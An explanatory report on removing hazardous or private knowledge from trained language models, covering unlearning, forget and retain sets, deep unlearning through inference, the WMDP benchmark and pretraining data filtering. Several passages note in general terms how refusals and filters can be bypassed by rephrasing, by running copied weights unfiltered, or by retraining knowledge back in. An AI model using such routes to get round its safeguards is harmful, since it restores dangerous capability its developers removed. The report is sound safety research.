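# Choosing Which Knowledge to Remove from a Trained AI Model When Several Items Must Go Together

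## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a model, and why must some items go together?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. After learning from enough text, it can also answer questions about history, family trees or chemistry, and its developers sometimes want to remove part of what it has learned. Techniques that try to do this after training are usually called machine unlearning. Interest in them grew out of privacy law. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), engineers and policymakers have seen unlearning since around 2016 as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection rules. Researchers have since proposed it for copyright disputes and for safety, where the aim is to remove knowledge of fields such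 as biology, chemistry or computer security that could help someone cause serious harm.

A removal request usually names a single item, such as a fact about a person. Removing that item alone often fails, because the model can still supply other facts from which anyone could infer it, or because a skill remains after one of its components is removed. The removal can also damage harmless knowledge that depends on the same parts of the model. Logicians have a theory of a similar problem, called contraction, in which a reasoner gives up a belief without adopting a new one. But a language model differs from such a reasoner, starting with how it stores information.

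### Weights, and why there is no record to delete

Text enters the program as numbers. The program multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). The adjustable numbers in this calculation are the model's weights. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random, so its first predictions are nonsense. Training compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next in a passage of text, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Training repeats this step across an enormous collection of text.

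A language model learns that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio from many passages in which the town's name follows his name and the word "born". Each passage shifts the weights a little, until the model gives "Ajaccio" a high probability when someone asks where he was born. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes all of a model's knowledge as statistical associations between tokens, and on this view a factual answer is a probable continuation of a question. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. A well-known fact therefore rarely has one source document that a developer could point to, and there is no reason to expect it to be stored in one weight either.

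Specific facts are easier to delete when a model keeps them in a database. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built this way. Its training text was marked up with database lookups, and the looked-up values were left out of the training signal to discourage the model from memorising them in its weights. General knowledge, such as that people have mothers and birthplaces, stays in the weights, while particular dates and towns are stored in database entries that each pair an entity and a relation with a value. To make this system forget Napoleon's birthplace, a developer deletes the entry. An ordinary language model has no such entry, and Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly find and delete a specific piece of information among its weights. Even with a database, a deleted fact may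 be easy to infer from other entries. If Napoleon had had a twin, for example, an entry for the twin's birthplace would reveal his.

For now, saying that a model "knows that Ron is Ginny's brother" means roughly that it reliably gives the right answer when asked. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They turn each fact into a multiple-choice question with "Unknown" among the options, and count the fact as known only if the model picks the right answer with enough confidence. Before applying that test, they correct the model's stated confidence to match how often it is right. Neither definition settles whether the model has beliefs, or whether its knowledge comes in separate items at all. The report later examines how accurate it is to say that a model "knows" something.

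### Four interventions

Before training, a developer can leave documents out of the data, and text that the model never sees cannot shift its weights. If the model already exists, this means training a new one from scratch on the remaining documents, which researchers often call the "gold standard" of removal. Retraining is usually far too expensive to repeat, since it discards all the earlier training. It also guarantees less than the name suggests. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model that never saw a particular phone number may still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. For dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes that filtering a concept out of the training text also removes its benign uses.

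Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer has some knowledge or capability. In one common form, the developer continues training with the aim reversed, so that each step makes an unwanted answer less likely. Other methods disturb the internal activity that unwanted topics produce.

The term "machine unlearning" is contested. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that it should keep its original, stricter meaning. In that sense, a procedure unlearns F, a precisely specified part of a training set D, if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one that the same training process would have produced from D without F. They object to applying the term to tasks defined by a policy, such as an instruction to forget Stephen King. Somebody has to decide whether that instruction covers his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion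 of the film adaptations, because this can't be determined from a list of training documents.

A model can meet one definition of removal and fail the other. Suppose F contains an article stating a fact, and a second article outside F states it too. A model retrained without F will probably still know the fact. The removal has succeeded by the strict definition, since the second article was legitimate training data, but it has failed if the developer wanted the knowledge gone because it was dangerous. The looser definition therefore suits hazardous knowledge, where the developer cares about what the model can still do and often doesn't know which documents taught it. However, Yoon and colleagues fairly object that some papers using the looser definition motivate their work by promising deletion, then measure only whether the model stops giving the expected answer. A model can stop giving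 that answer while the influence of the training data remains.

Editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a specified new answer about a particular fact. For example, an edited model might name Lyon when a user asks for the capital of France. Unlearning need not specify a new answer. In practice the two can overlap, because developers sometimes remove knowledge by replacing it with false answers.

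The remaining option is to leave the knowledge in the model and block its expression. A developer can train the model to reply "I don't know" to certain questions, or add filters that inspect the user's requests and the model's responses. Training a refusal alters the weights, but its aim is to change the model's output. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a filter leaves the knowledge in the weights unchanged. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains the information.

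Blocking may be enough when the developer controls all access to the model. It protects less well against someone who can find a phrasing that avoids the refusal, or who has a copy of the weights and can run the model without the filter. *ConceptGuard* cites the vulnerability of refusals as a reason to try unlearning, but adds that current unlearning methods may only obscure the knowledge they are supposed to remove.

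### The forget set, the retain set and collateral loss

A developer who chooses unlearning has to specify with examples what the model should lose and what it should keep. The forget set contains the facts, questions or documents chosen for removal. The retain set contains examples that protect the knowledge which should stay. Under the strict definition, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, but developers often cannot store or obtain all of that. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) instead uses a sample of texts close in subject to the forget set and general text from sources such as Wikipedia. If the forget set concerns one fictitious author, the closely related texts are facts about other fictitious authors. They matter because a careless update is likely to damage that knowledge first.

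Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give a general form for the quantity that most such methods try to make small:

cost = a × (forget loss) + b × (retain loss) + c × (distance from the original weights)

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, or as its internal activity on that set moves away from its original activity. The retain loss falls as the model does better on the retain set. The last term, which some methods omit, discourages large changes to the weights. By choosing a, b and c, the developer decides how much harmless knowledge to risk for a more thorough removal.

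This sum does not represent the fact that one item implies another. The procedure works to suppress whatever the developer put in the forget set and preserve whatever they put in the retain set, even if a fact in the retain set lets someone infer the target. Harmless knowledge outside both sets is protected only by its general resemblance to the retained examples, and some of it may be lost.

That disappearance is collateral loss, the loss of harmless knowledge or ability during removal. Some of it is predictable. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who removes everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form to be sure of removing Spiderman. This probably removes the target, but also a great deal that nobody wanted to lose. Other losses are harder to foresee, because removing a chosen group of facts may change the answers to questions that look unrelated.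 A forget set can therefore be too small to achieve its purpose, but enlarging it without care can cause too much collateral loss for the set to be usable.

### Why some items must go together

**One item may follow from others.** Wang and colleagues use the Weasley family from the *Harry Potter* novels as an example. Suppose a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings. After unlearning, the model no longer answers a direct question about this correctly, but it still contains the facts that Ron is a child of Arthur and Molly Weasley and that Ginny is too. Anyone who asks for those two facts can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

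In this example, the sibling relation is the target, the item the developer wants to remove for its own sake, and the two parent-child facts are supporting facts. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "deep unlearning" for removing a target together with enough supporting facts that it can no longer be inferred from what remains. This may not require removing every supporting fact. Removing either parent-child fact blocks this particular inference, so the developer can choose between them. But the model may also know that Ron and Ginny are each siblings of Bill, in which case the developer needs to block the inference from those facts too.

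Wu and colleagues consider an adversary who extracts the supporting facts from the model one at a time and draws the conclusion himself, so a model's poor reasoning offers little protection. An adversary can do this even if the conclusion never appears in the training text. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia, anyone who reads both can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even though no single document contains that fact.

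Facts that follow from the target can also reveal it. *Position* asks whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. That sentence does not name the city, but a user who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can recover the target from it.

**One skill may need several pieces of knowledge.** To do long division, for example, a person or a program needs to know place value, some multiplication, subtraction, and the order of the steps. The skill consists in using these together. It isn't another fact that follows from them, in the way that two people being siblings follows from who their parents are. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is typically something local such as a fact, from a capability, which arises when many pieces of knowledge interact, perhaps from different fields.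 Harmless pieces of knowledge can therefore combine into a harmful capability.

This makes the forget set harder to choose. A model that has lost the multiplication tables might still divide by adding the same number repeatedly. Removing subtraction would do more damage to long division, but it would also ruin the model's ability to work out change in a shop. For family facts, a developer can write down the rules that lead from parents to siblings. Few skills come with such a list, and the developer may not know every way the model could replace a missing part. Checking that the model has lost the original examples doesn't help much either. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. The model might later fail to reproduce any of those solutions and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on them.

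**The same weights may serve several facts.** Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, and his mother's name was Letizia. Neither fact implies the other, but both concern the same man and often occur in the same sentences, so training may have used some of the same weights for both. An update that makes "Ajaccio" less probable could then also affect the answer "Letizia". Zhao and colleagues describe factual knowledge and language skill as entangled across the weights in this way, and Barez and colleagues warn that a single change to the weights may affect several capabilities.

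When items are linked by inference or by a skill, the developer has reason to add them to the forget set, because leaving them in place would defeat the purpose of the removal. If items share weights, removing one may also remove others whether or not the developer wants that, and the usual remedy is to put the harmless ones in the retain set. Items can be logically linked without sharing many weights, and the reverse is also possible. Ron's parentage and Ginny's together imply the target but might rest on largely different weights, while two logically unrelated facts might be hard to change separately. Experiments are needed to determine how finely a model's weights can be told apart.

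### Many requests at once

Items can also go together because the requests to remove them arrive together. Thousands of people may ask a company to remove their personal data, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer who retrains from scratch could collect the requests and handle a batch in each new run. Unlearning is less expensive than retraining but raises the same choice. Xu and colleagues distinguish single requests, batches, and streams in which one request follows another. In a stream, each operation begins with a model that earlier operations have changed, and Barez and colleagues fear that small losses will accumulate. They leave open whether developers should combine requests before acting on them. If developers wait, the unwanted knowledge stays in use until the batch is ready.

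A batch of removals is a joint removal only if the developer chooses the items with regard to one another. In the Weasley example, suppose one request is to remove the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and another is to remove the fact that Ron and Bill are. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the only supporting facts are that Ron, Ginny and Bill are each children of Arthur and Molly. A developer handling the requests one at a time might remove Ginny's parentage for the first and Bill's for the second. By considering both requests together, the developer can see that removing Ron's parentage is enough to satisfy both, which lets the model keep one more harmless fact.

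## How do developers decide which hazardous knowledge a model should lose?

In the Weasley example, the developer can state the target in one sentence. Developers can rarely specify hazardous knowledge so briefly. A company may want its model to be useless to someone planning a biological attack, but nobody can list every fact that would help such a person, and many of those facts would also appear in ordinary textbooks. The company has to turn its worry about what people might do into a set of documents or questions that a training procedure can use.

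In the best-documented method, developers first describe how someone could cause harm, then choose the relevant fields of knowledge, divide each field into subtopics, and collect texts or questions to represent each subtopic. Mistakes at one stage carry into the next, so if the description of the harm leaves out an important step, careful work on the documents is unlikely to make up for the omission.

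### From a threat model to subtopics

A threat model describes who might cause harm, which steps they would have to take, and where a language model could help them. Suppose a bakery wants its customer-service model to be unable to help a rival copy its secret loaf. The rival has to buy the right flour, raise a sourdough starter, prove the dough and bake it. If any amateur can manage the flour and the oven but most people fail at the starter, the bakery should concentrate on removing knowledge about starters. The threat model should also state whether the rival can only question the model through the bakery's website or has a copy of its weights and can train it further.

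Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, went through these stages for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Researchers use it to measure a model's hazardous knowledge and to test whether unlearning has removed that knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

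Li and colleagues described an attack in each field as a chain of stages. The biological chain goes from planning through design, construction and testing. The cybersecurity chain goes from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a computer after breaking into it. The researchers then wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer along the way and grouped them under six headings in biology and eight in each of the other two fields.

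The threat model also determined how many questions cover each stage of a cyberattack. Li and colleagues judged that finding a software flaw and writing a program to exploit it is often the hardest stage, and that language models could help a great deal with it. About two-thirds of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions concern that stage, while only 21 concern gathering information.

Li and colleagues discussed which areas of biology to include with outside biosecurity specialists, and sorted knowledge into three broad levels of hazard instead of scoring each subtopic. This makes it hard to tell how close a particular decision was. One of the six biology headings, with 345 of the 1,520 questions, covers a technique used in gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledged the medical benefits, but believed that wide access to this knowledge would do the public little good and could do active harm.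 Other specialists could reasonably weigh the benefits and harms differently.

A common objection is that people are stopped by a lack of equipment and materials rather than knowledge, so removing knowledge from a model achieves little. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get, and that some knowledge helps people get around the obstacles to obtaining it. They add that knowing about a more dangerous threat raises the expected harm even if other obstacles remain. These are good reasons to care about knowledge, but they don't show how much a model adds to what a person could find elsewhere. Li and colleagues say that some of the biology they included is mostly material that a low-skilled person could find through routine online searches.

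### Why the questions stop short of the hazard

Anyone who downloaded a public test containing the most dangerous knowledge would get that knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazard, is closely related to it, or forms one part of it. Similarly, the bakery could test for its secret recipe without publishing it by asking how to keep a starter alive, how bakers make a similar loaf, and how long that kind of dough should prove. A model that fails all of these questions probably can't reproduce the secret loaf either.

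The plan divides knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general knowledge, such as school biology, which Li and colleagues wanted models to keep. The highest is directly dangerous knowledge, which the benchmark doesn't contain. Its questions cover the middle level, and Li and colleagues hope that a model which loses this level will lose the highest one too. Like the smaller Weasley example, this assumes that removing some items will remove others, but here nobody has written down the rules that connect one level to the next.

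Li and colleagues had the questions checked in several rounds to keep the top level out. Domain experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Because most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, two more experts then judged every question in those fields. Lawyers also helped assess the set against United States export controls, which restrict the publication of some technical information.

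In biology this process removed 122 questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that public scores reflect performance on the withheld questions. However, the withheld questions came from the same writing process and threat model, and they also test recall by multiple choice. They can't show whether a person using the unlearned model would make less progress on a real project.

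Li and colleagues are more cautious about what a WMDP score shows about a single model. They say a model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Part of a good score may also reflect patterns in the answer options rather than knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

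### From questions to documents

Li and colleagues used the questions only for the exam and collected documents for the forget set, because they wanted a method that removes a whole field after seeing only a sample of it. In biology, the documents were research papers (24,453 by O'Brien and colleagues' count), including those that the question writers had drawn on. The exam is less independent than it sounds because the questions and the forget set share sources.

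For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for passages containing chosen keywords. They then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 using criteria written by people, and kept those that scored 9 or higher, so the model made the final decision on each passage. To qualify, a passage had to give enough technical detail for a reader to act on, which excluded textbook passages that only discussed an offensive technique.

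For chemistry, they only published questions to measure what models know. They did not try to unlearn it because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. A developer can reasonably consider a field dangerous enough to monitor without deciding to remove it.

The retain set mattered as much as the forget set. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to protect those subjects, but their unlearning method, now known as RMU, worked better when the retained text was quite unlike the forget set, because closely related text tended to teach the model the unwanted material again. They used Wikipedia text instead, so nothing in the retain set marked where the removal should stop. In one model with 7 billion weights, the score on college biology barely moved, from 65.3 to 64.6 percent, but the score on introductory virology fell from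 52.4 to 22.9 percent, which is no better than guessing. The score on computer security fell from 63 to 50 percent.

Later researchers have often adopted these choices. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, for example, uses WMDP's documents as its forget set and the same kind of Wikipedia text as its retain set. This makes results easier to compare, but work published in 2026 still relies on one group's 2024 judgement of what counts as hazardous. Xu and colleagues warn more generally that a convenient forget set can leave out records that also contributed to what the model knows.

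### Choosing before training

A developer who filters the training data has to choose what to remove before training, and for far more text than unlearning requires. Unlearning can start from a sample of text that represents a field, but to filter, the developer needs a rule that can be applied to every one of the hundreds of millions of documents in a modern training set.

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested such a rule by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They first had a language model extract specialised terms from WMDP's biology papers, then searched every document in the training data for those terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained too few to cause concern and were kept. The researchers could either discard all the rest or pass them to a classifier, a smaller model that estimates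 how likely a text is to contain the unwanted knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues trained this classifier on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. Its main examples were scientific papers, and a classifier that has seen only papers may miss the same knowledge in a news story or a lecture, so they had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lecture transcripts and exams. Building and running the whole filter added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

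Training had two phases, a long one on general web text and a short one with more specialised material. In both phases, the strong filter discarded every document that the word search caught. The weak filter did the same in the long phase but used the classifier in the short one, so that some harmless science could stay in the training data.

| Training data | Removed, long phase | Removed, short phase | Biology questions, options shown | Biology questions, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
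|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

MMLU is a widely used exam covering 57 school and university subjects. In the version with hidden options, the researchers score each possible answer separately so that the model can't compare them. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on that version. They did somewhat better than guessing when they could see the options, perhaps because a model can learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

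General knowledge hardly declined, at least on these measures. O'Brien and colleagues also tested harmless biology separately, but they left out virology and medical genomics because both overlap with WMDP's topics. A filter of this kind would be most likely to remove something useful in those subjects, so the size of the loss is less certain for neighbouring science than for everything else.

Filtering's larger advantage was that it made the knowledge harder to put back. When the researchers tried, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the biology papers, over ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a modest amount of training for a determined adversary. They think collecting suitable text may be harder than the training itself, though nobody has measured how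 hard.

The filtered models still did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Filtering had kept particular facts out of the weights but left the models generally able to read and understand a paper on the subject. This is a serious gap for a model that can search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model.

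If this were an argument for filtering in general, my main reservation would be about the boundary, because the search terms, many of the classifier's examples and the text for the attacks came from WMDP's papers, and the test questions came from WMDP too.

The experiment therefore shows that a filter can enforce WMDP's boundary. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not examine whether that boundary is in the right place.

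Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. Anthropic tried six classifiers and got the best results from one built on a small model in its Claude 3 Sonnet series, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic Uses Claude 3 Sonnet Small Model to Efficiently Detect and Remove CBRN Data*, which relayed the company's posts.

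Chen and colleagues report that filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent relative to chance, and that useful capabilities survived. An unofficial summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the scores as 33.7 percent before filtering and 30.8 percent after. If guessing would get 25 percent, the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. On those figures, the unfiltered model knew rather little to begin with, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that knows a lot. O'Brien has described Anthropic's findings as similar to his own team's. They do point in the same direction, though the two teams used different tests and Anthropic's filter covered more fields.

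Developers have also used filtering in some released products. According to OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model gpt-oss, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer has a strong reason to remove hazardous knowledge before release.

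### The dispute over dual-use knowledge

If the bakery removes everything about yeast and fermentation, the rival gets no help, but neither does a customer who brews beer or wants to know why bread rises. If it removes only the secret recipe, those customers still get help, but the rival can ask about starters, flour and proving times and work out something close. Similarly, a broad forget set removes knowledge that is useful for science and defence, while a narrow one leaves related knowledge that can substitute for what was removed.

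How much a broad removal damages other knowledge depends on which subjects are closely related to the one removed. Li and colleagues tried unlearning three harmless school and university subjects, using textbooks as the forget sets. Removing physics lowered the physics score from 38.8 to 22.2 percent and barely changed the mathematics score. Removing law lowered the law score from 56.7 to 22.9 percent, but it also lowered the score for jurisprudence, which they had wanted to keep, from 71.3 to 32.4 percent.

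Li and colleagues think that the balance also differs between hazardous fields. Most cybersecurity knowledge serves defenders as well as attackers, so removing it may hurt both equally. They argue that some categories of biology knowledge are mainly useful for attack, and that a model could lose these without much harm to medicine or work on countermeasures. They conclude that their biology questions may be better suited to guiding removal, while the cybersecurity questions remain useful for measurement. The argument is plausible, but the collapse in virology scores shows that choosing a mainly offensive topic doesn't by itself confine removal to it.

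Developers can set the boundary by choosing a probability threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier estimates how likely each document is to be hazardous, and the filter removes documents that reach the threshold. In the short training phase, a threshold of about 1 percent removed 5 percent of documents, while a threshold of 50 percent removed 2 percent. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much, which suits a developer who worries more about missing a hazardous document than losing a harmless one. A university training a model for biologists might instead err towards removing too little.

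Finer filters could ease the trade-off. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which in principle lets a model learn from the harmless parts of a paper that also contains a hazardous passage. The paper also reports that filtering can tolerate labeling mistakes if the developer uses enough computation in training. Developers still have to decide which tokens should count as hazardous.

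Another response is to give different people different models. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned version and approved researchers and security professionals the original. O'Brien and colleagues propose letting a filtered model consult a database of dual-use knowledge, but only for trusted users. Both schemes shift the difficulty from judging knowledge to judging people, since the company has to verify who its customers are and what they intend. They also require the company to keep control of the weights.

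In *ConceptGuard*, Sahil Kale and Ian Harris argue that a model should lose the harmful uses of a concept and keep the benign ones, rather than simply lose more or fewer facts. They built a test with 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 concepts. A pair about persuasive writing, for instance, might match a request for a fraudulent letter with a request for a charity appeal. The harmful examples are replies that an older OpenAI model gave to prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers. The newer GPT-5 labelled each reply with a concept and wrote its benign counterpart, and two graduate students supervised the work.

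Kale and Harris trained models on both halves of the pairs and then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. Their main measure, a separation score, is the model's helpfulness on benign requests minus its harmfulness on harmful ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, the best method reached 0.31, while a copy that had learned only the benign half reached 0.62. The bluntest method, which mainly makes the harmful replies less probable, reduced harmfulness from 0.65 to 0.08 but also reduced helpfulness from 0.59 to 0.22. Shrinking the forget set made little difference to the separation. The concepts that a method separated well also varied between models, so a developer can't assume that success with one model will carry over to another.

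These results call for some caution. Different models wrote the harmful and benign examples, so a method might separate them by style. Kale and Harris say in one place that each result averages three runs and in another that they did one run per setting, so small differences are hard to trust. They also left out concepts they considered inherently malicious, so the test covers harms such as fraud and disinformation but not catastrophic ones.

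If exactly the same knowledge serves the harmful and the benign use, a model that keeps the benign use still has that knowledge. The training has changed only when the model reveals it, which is closer to refusal than to removal. A model trained to refuse the harmful prompts scored 0.43 on the benchmark, ahead of every unlearning method. This result fits that reading, though Kale and Harris acknowledge that the comparison doesn't test whether the capability has gone. Their goal makes more sense as removal when the harmful use depends on extra facts, as copying the secret loaf depends on its exact proportions. A developer can then put those facts in the forget set and leave the rest of baking alone.

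### Who decides, and what they publish

Xu and colleagues distinguish between the people who request a removal, approve it, and carry it out. In privacy cases these are often different people, and the person who asks can see whether the company complied. With hazardous knowledge, the developer can fill all three roles. Outside specialists influence the decision mostly by writing benchmarks that developers and researchers adopt.

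Companies publish which fields worry them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's safety tests, covers dual-use capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, in cybersecurity, and in harmful manipulation. Manipulation is poorly suited to selection by document because it is less a body of specialised facts than a way of using ordinary knowledge about people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

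A developer may also test for a capability without removing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity. Safeguards at that level make sense only if the company thinks the model may still have the capability. Developers can combine such safeguards with filtering. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an outline of a developer's safety framework that lists training data filtering together with staged access and monitoring after release. Under that framework, independent outside assessment "may" inform the decision to go ahead, so the developer can decide without it.

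Refusals and input filters protect only where the developer controls every route to the model, as EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post also argues, and only while the developer keeps them switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that 133 million chats had taken place without the filters over eleven months. That figure is not evidence that anyone misused the chats, but the filters would not have been needed for hazardous knowledge the model had never learned.

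Outsiders have had much less information about what companies remove. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they judged the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about training data because of competition and copyright concerns.

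Developers also have a safety reason for some secrecy, since a list of the removed documents could show an attacker what to read. WMDP's biology papers are available only to researchers who apply for them. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text that their filter removed, but they published their code, their models, the share of documents removed and the scores before and after filtering. A company could release at least the last two without telling an attacker anything useful.

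## If one fact must go, which other facts must go with it?

A developer who has chosen a fact to remove must also find the other facts from which it could be inferred. When Wu and colleagues defined deep unlearning in 2024, they started with family relationships, where a short list of rules covers most of the inferences. Later researchers question the model to find the supporting facts instead of relying on a fixed list of rules, and then calculate which of those facts would do the least damage if removed.

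### Deductive closure and minimal sets

Wu and colleagues write a fact as two objects joined by a relation. The target in their main example is (Camila, child, Wyatt), meaning that Camila's child is Wyatt. They also list rules by which some facts yield another, such as:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

For example, X could be Camila, Y Wyatt and Z a man called Xavier. If a model has learned that Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier, anyone who extracts those two facts can conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child. Under the rule, this is certain, although in a real family Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage.

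The deductive closure of a collection of facts contains those facts and everything that follows from them in one or more steps under the rules. Wu and colleagues write it as Ω(K, R), where K is the collection of facts and R is the list of rules, and define it as the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules can add nothing new. If K holds only the two facts about Xavier, and R only the rule above, the closure consists of those two facts and the target.

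Let U be the facts that a model loses during unlearning, so that K \ U is what remains. The operation deeply unlearns a target k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

The target must be neither among the remaining facts nor derivable from them. A model that loses only the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt doesn't meet this condition. It must also lose either the fact about Wyatt's father or the fact about Camila's husband. Losing both would also work, but one of those losses would be unnecessary.

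A deep unlearning set is minimal if removing all of it makes the target impossible to derive, but removing only part of it does not. The example has two such sets, each containing the target and one of the two facts about Xavier. In the theory of contraction, the two facts about Xavier form a kernel, which is a minimal set of beliefs that together imply a target.

A set can be minimal without being the smallest one available. Suppose the model also knows that Xavier's wife is Camila. Removing the target and Wyatt's parentage is still enough. A developer who would rather remove the marriage than the parentage must remove both statements of the marriage, because each implies the other. That set has three members but is still minimal, since restoring any one of them would restore the target.

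The definition covers only what the model retains, but an adversary can also use other sources. If the marriage appears in a public register, the adversary can look it up there and get Wyatt's parentage from the model, so removing the marriage from the model would not prevent this. The developer should remove whichever fact is harder to find elsewhere, but none of the selection methods described below accounts for this.

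### Searching and pruning

A sizeable family network has too many ways to deduce a target fact for anyone to work out by hand which minimal sets of facts to remove. Wu and colleagues find these sets with a randomised search followed by pruning.

The search starts with a list containing only the target fact. The program takes a fact off the list and finds every group of facts that would imply it through a single rule. If no fact in a group is already marked for removal, the program marks one at random and adds it to the list, because that fact may itself follow from others. The program repeats this until the list is empty.

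In the Camila example, the program might mark her marriage to Xavier. It would then also mark "Xavier's wife is Camila", because that implies the marriage. On another run, it might mark only Wyatt's parentage, if no other fact implied it.

The search can mark more facts than necessary, because a fact marked late may block a route that an earlier one already blocked. The program therefore goes through the marked facts in random order and restores each one unless doing so would make the target derivable again. The facts that remain marked form a minimal set.

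Repeating the whole procedure with different random choices produces different minimal sets. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 such sets for more than half of the facts in their test. They did not try to guarantee that they had found them all, because identifying the minimal set that best matches a given removal can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

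### Recall, accuracy and the 2024 test

Wu and colleagues use the minimal sets to score a removal. Recall is the largest share of any minimal set M that the model has lost:

recall = max over M of |U ∩ M| / |M|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps. A perfect removal scores 1 on both measures. In the simple Camila example, each minimal set contains the target and one other fact, so recall is 1/2 if the model loses only the target. If the model loses a whole minimal set and also Wyatt's birthplace, recall is 1 but accuracy is below 1.

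If a removal's true recall is below 1, somebody can still derive the target, because any removal that blocks every derivation must contain a whole minimal set. A removal with a recall of 0.8 may have erased most of the right facts, but it has still failed by the definition of deep unlearning, so recall does not measure degrees of safety.

Wu and colleagues invented a community of 100 people across four generations for their experiment and called the dataset EDU-RELAT. It has 400 family facts, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about family relationships. They had first considered using a real knowledge base, but the available ones had gaps, such as an entry for country A bordering country B with no entry for B bordering A. It was also hard to find a wording that reliably showed whether a model knew a fact.

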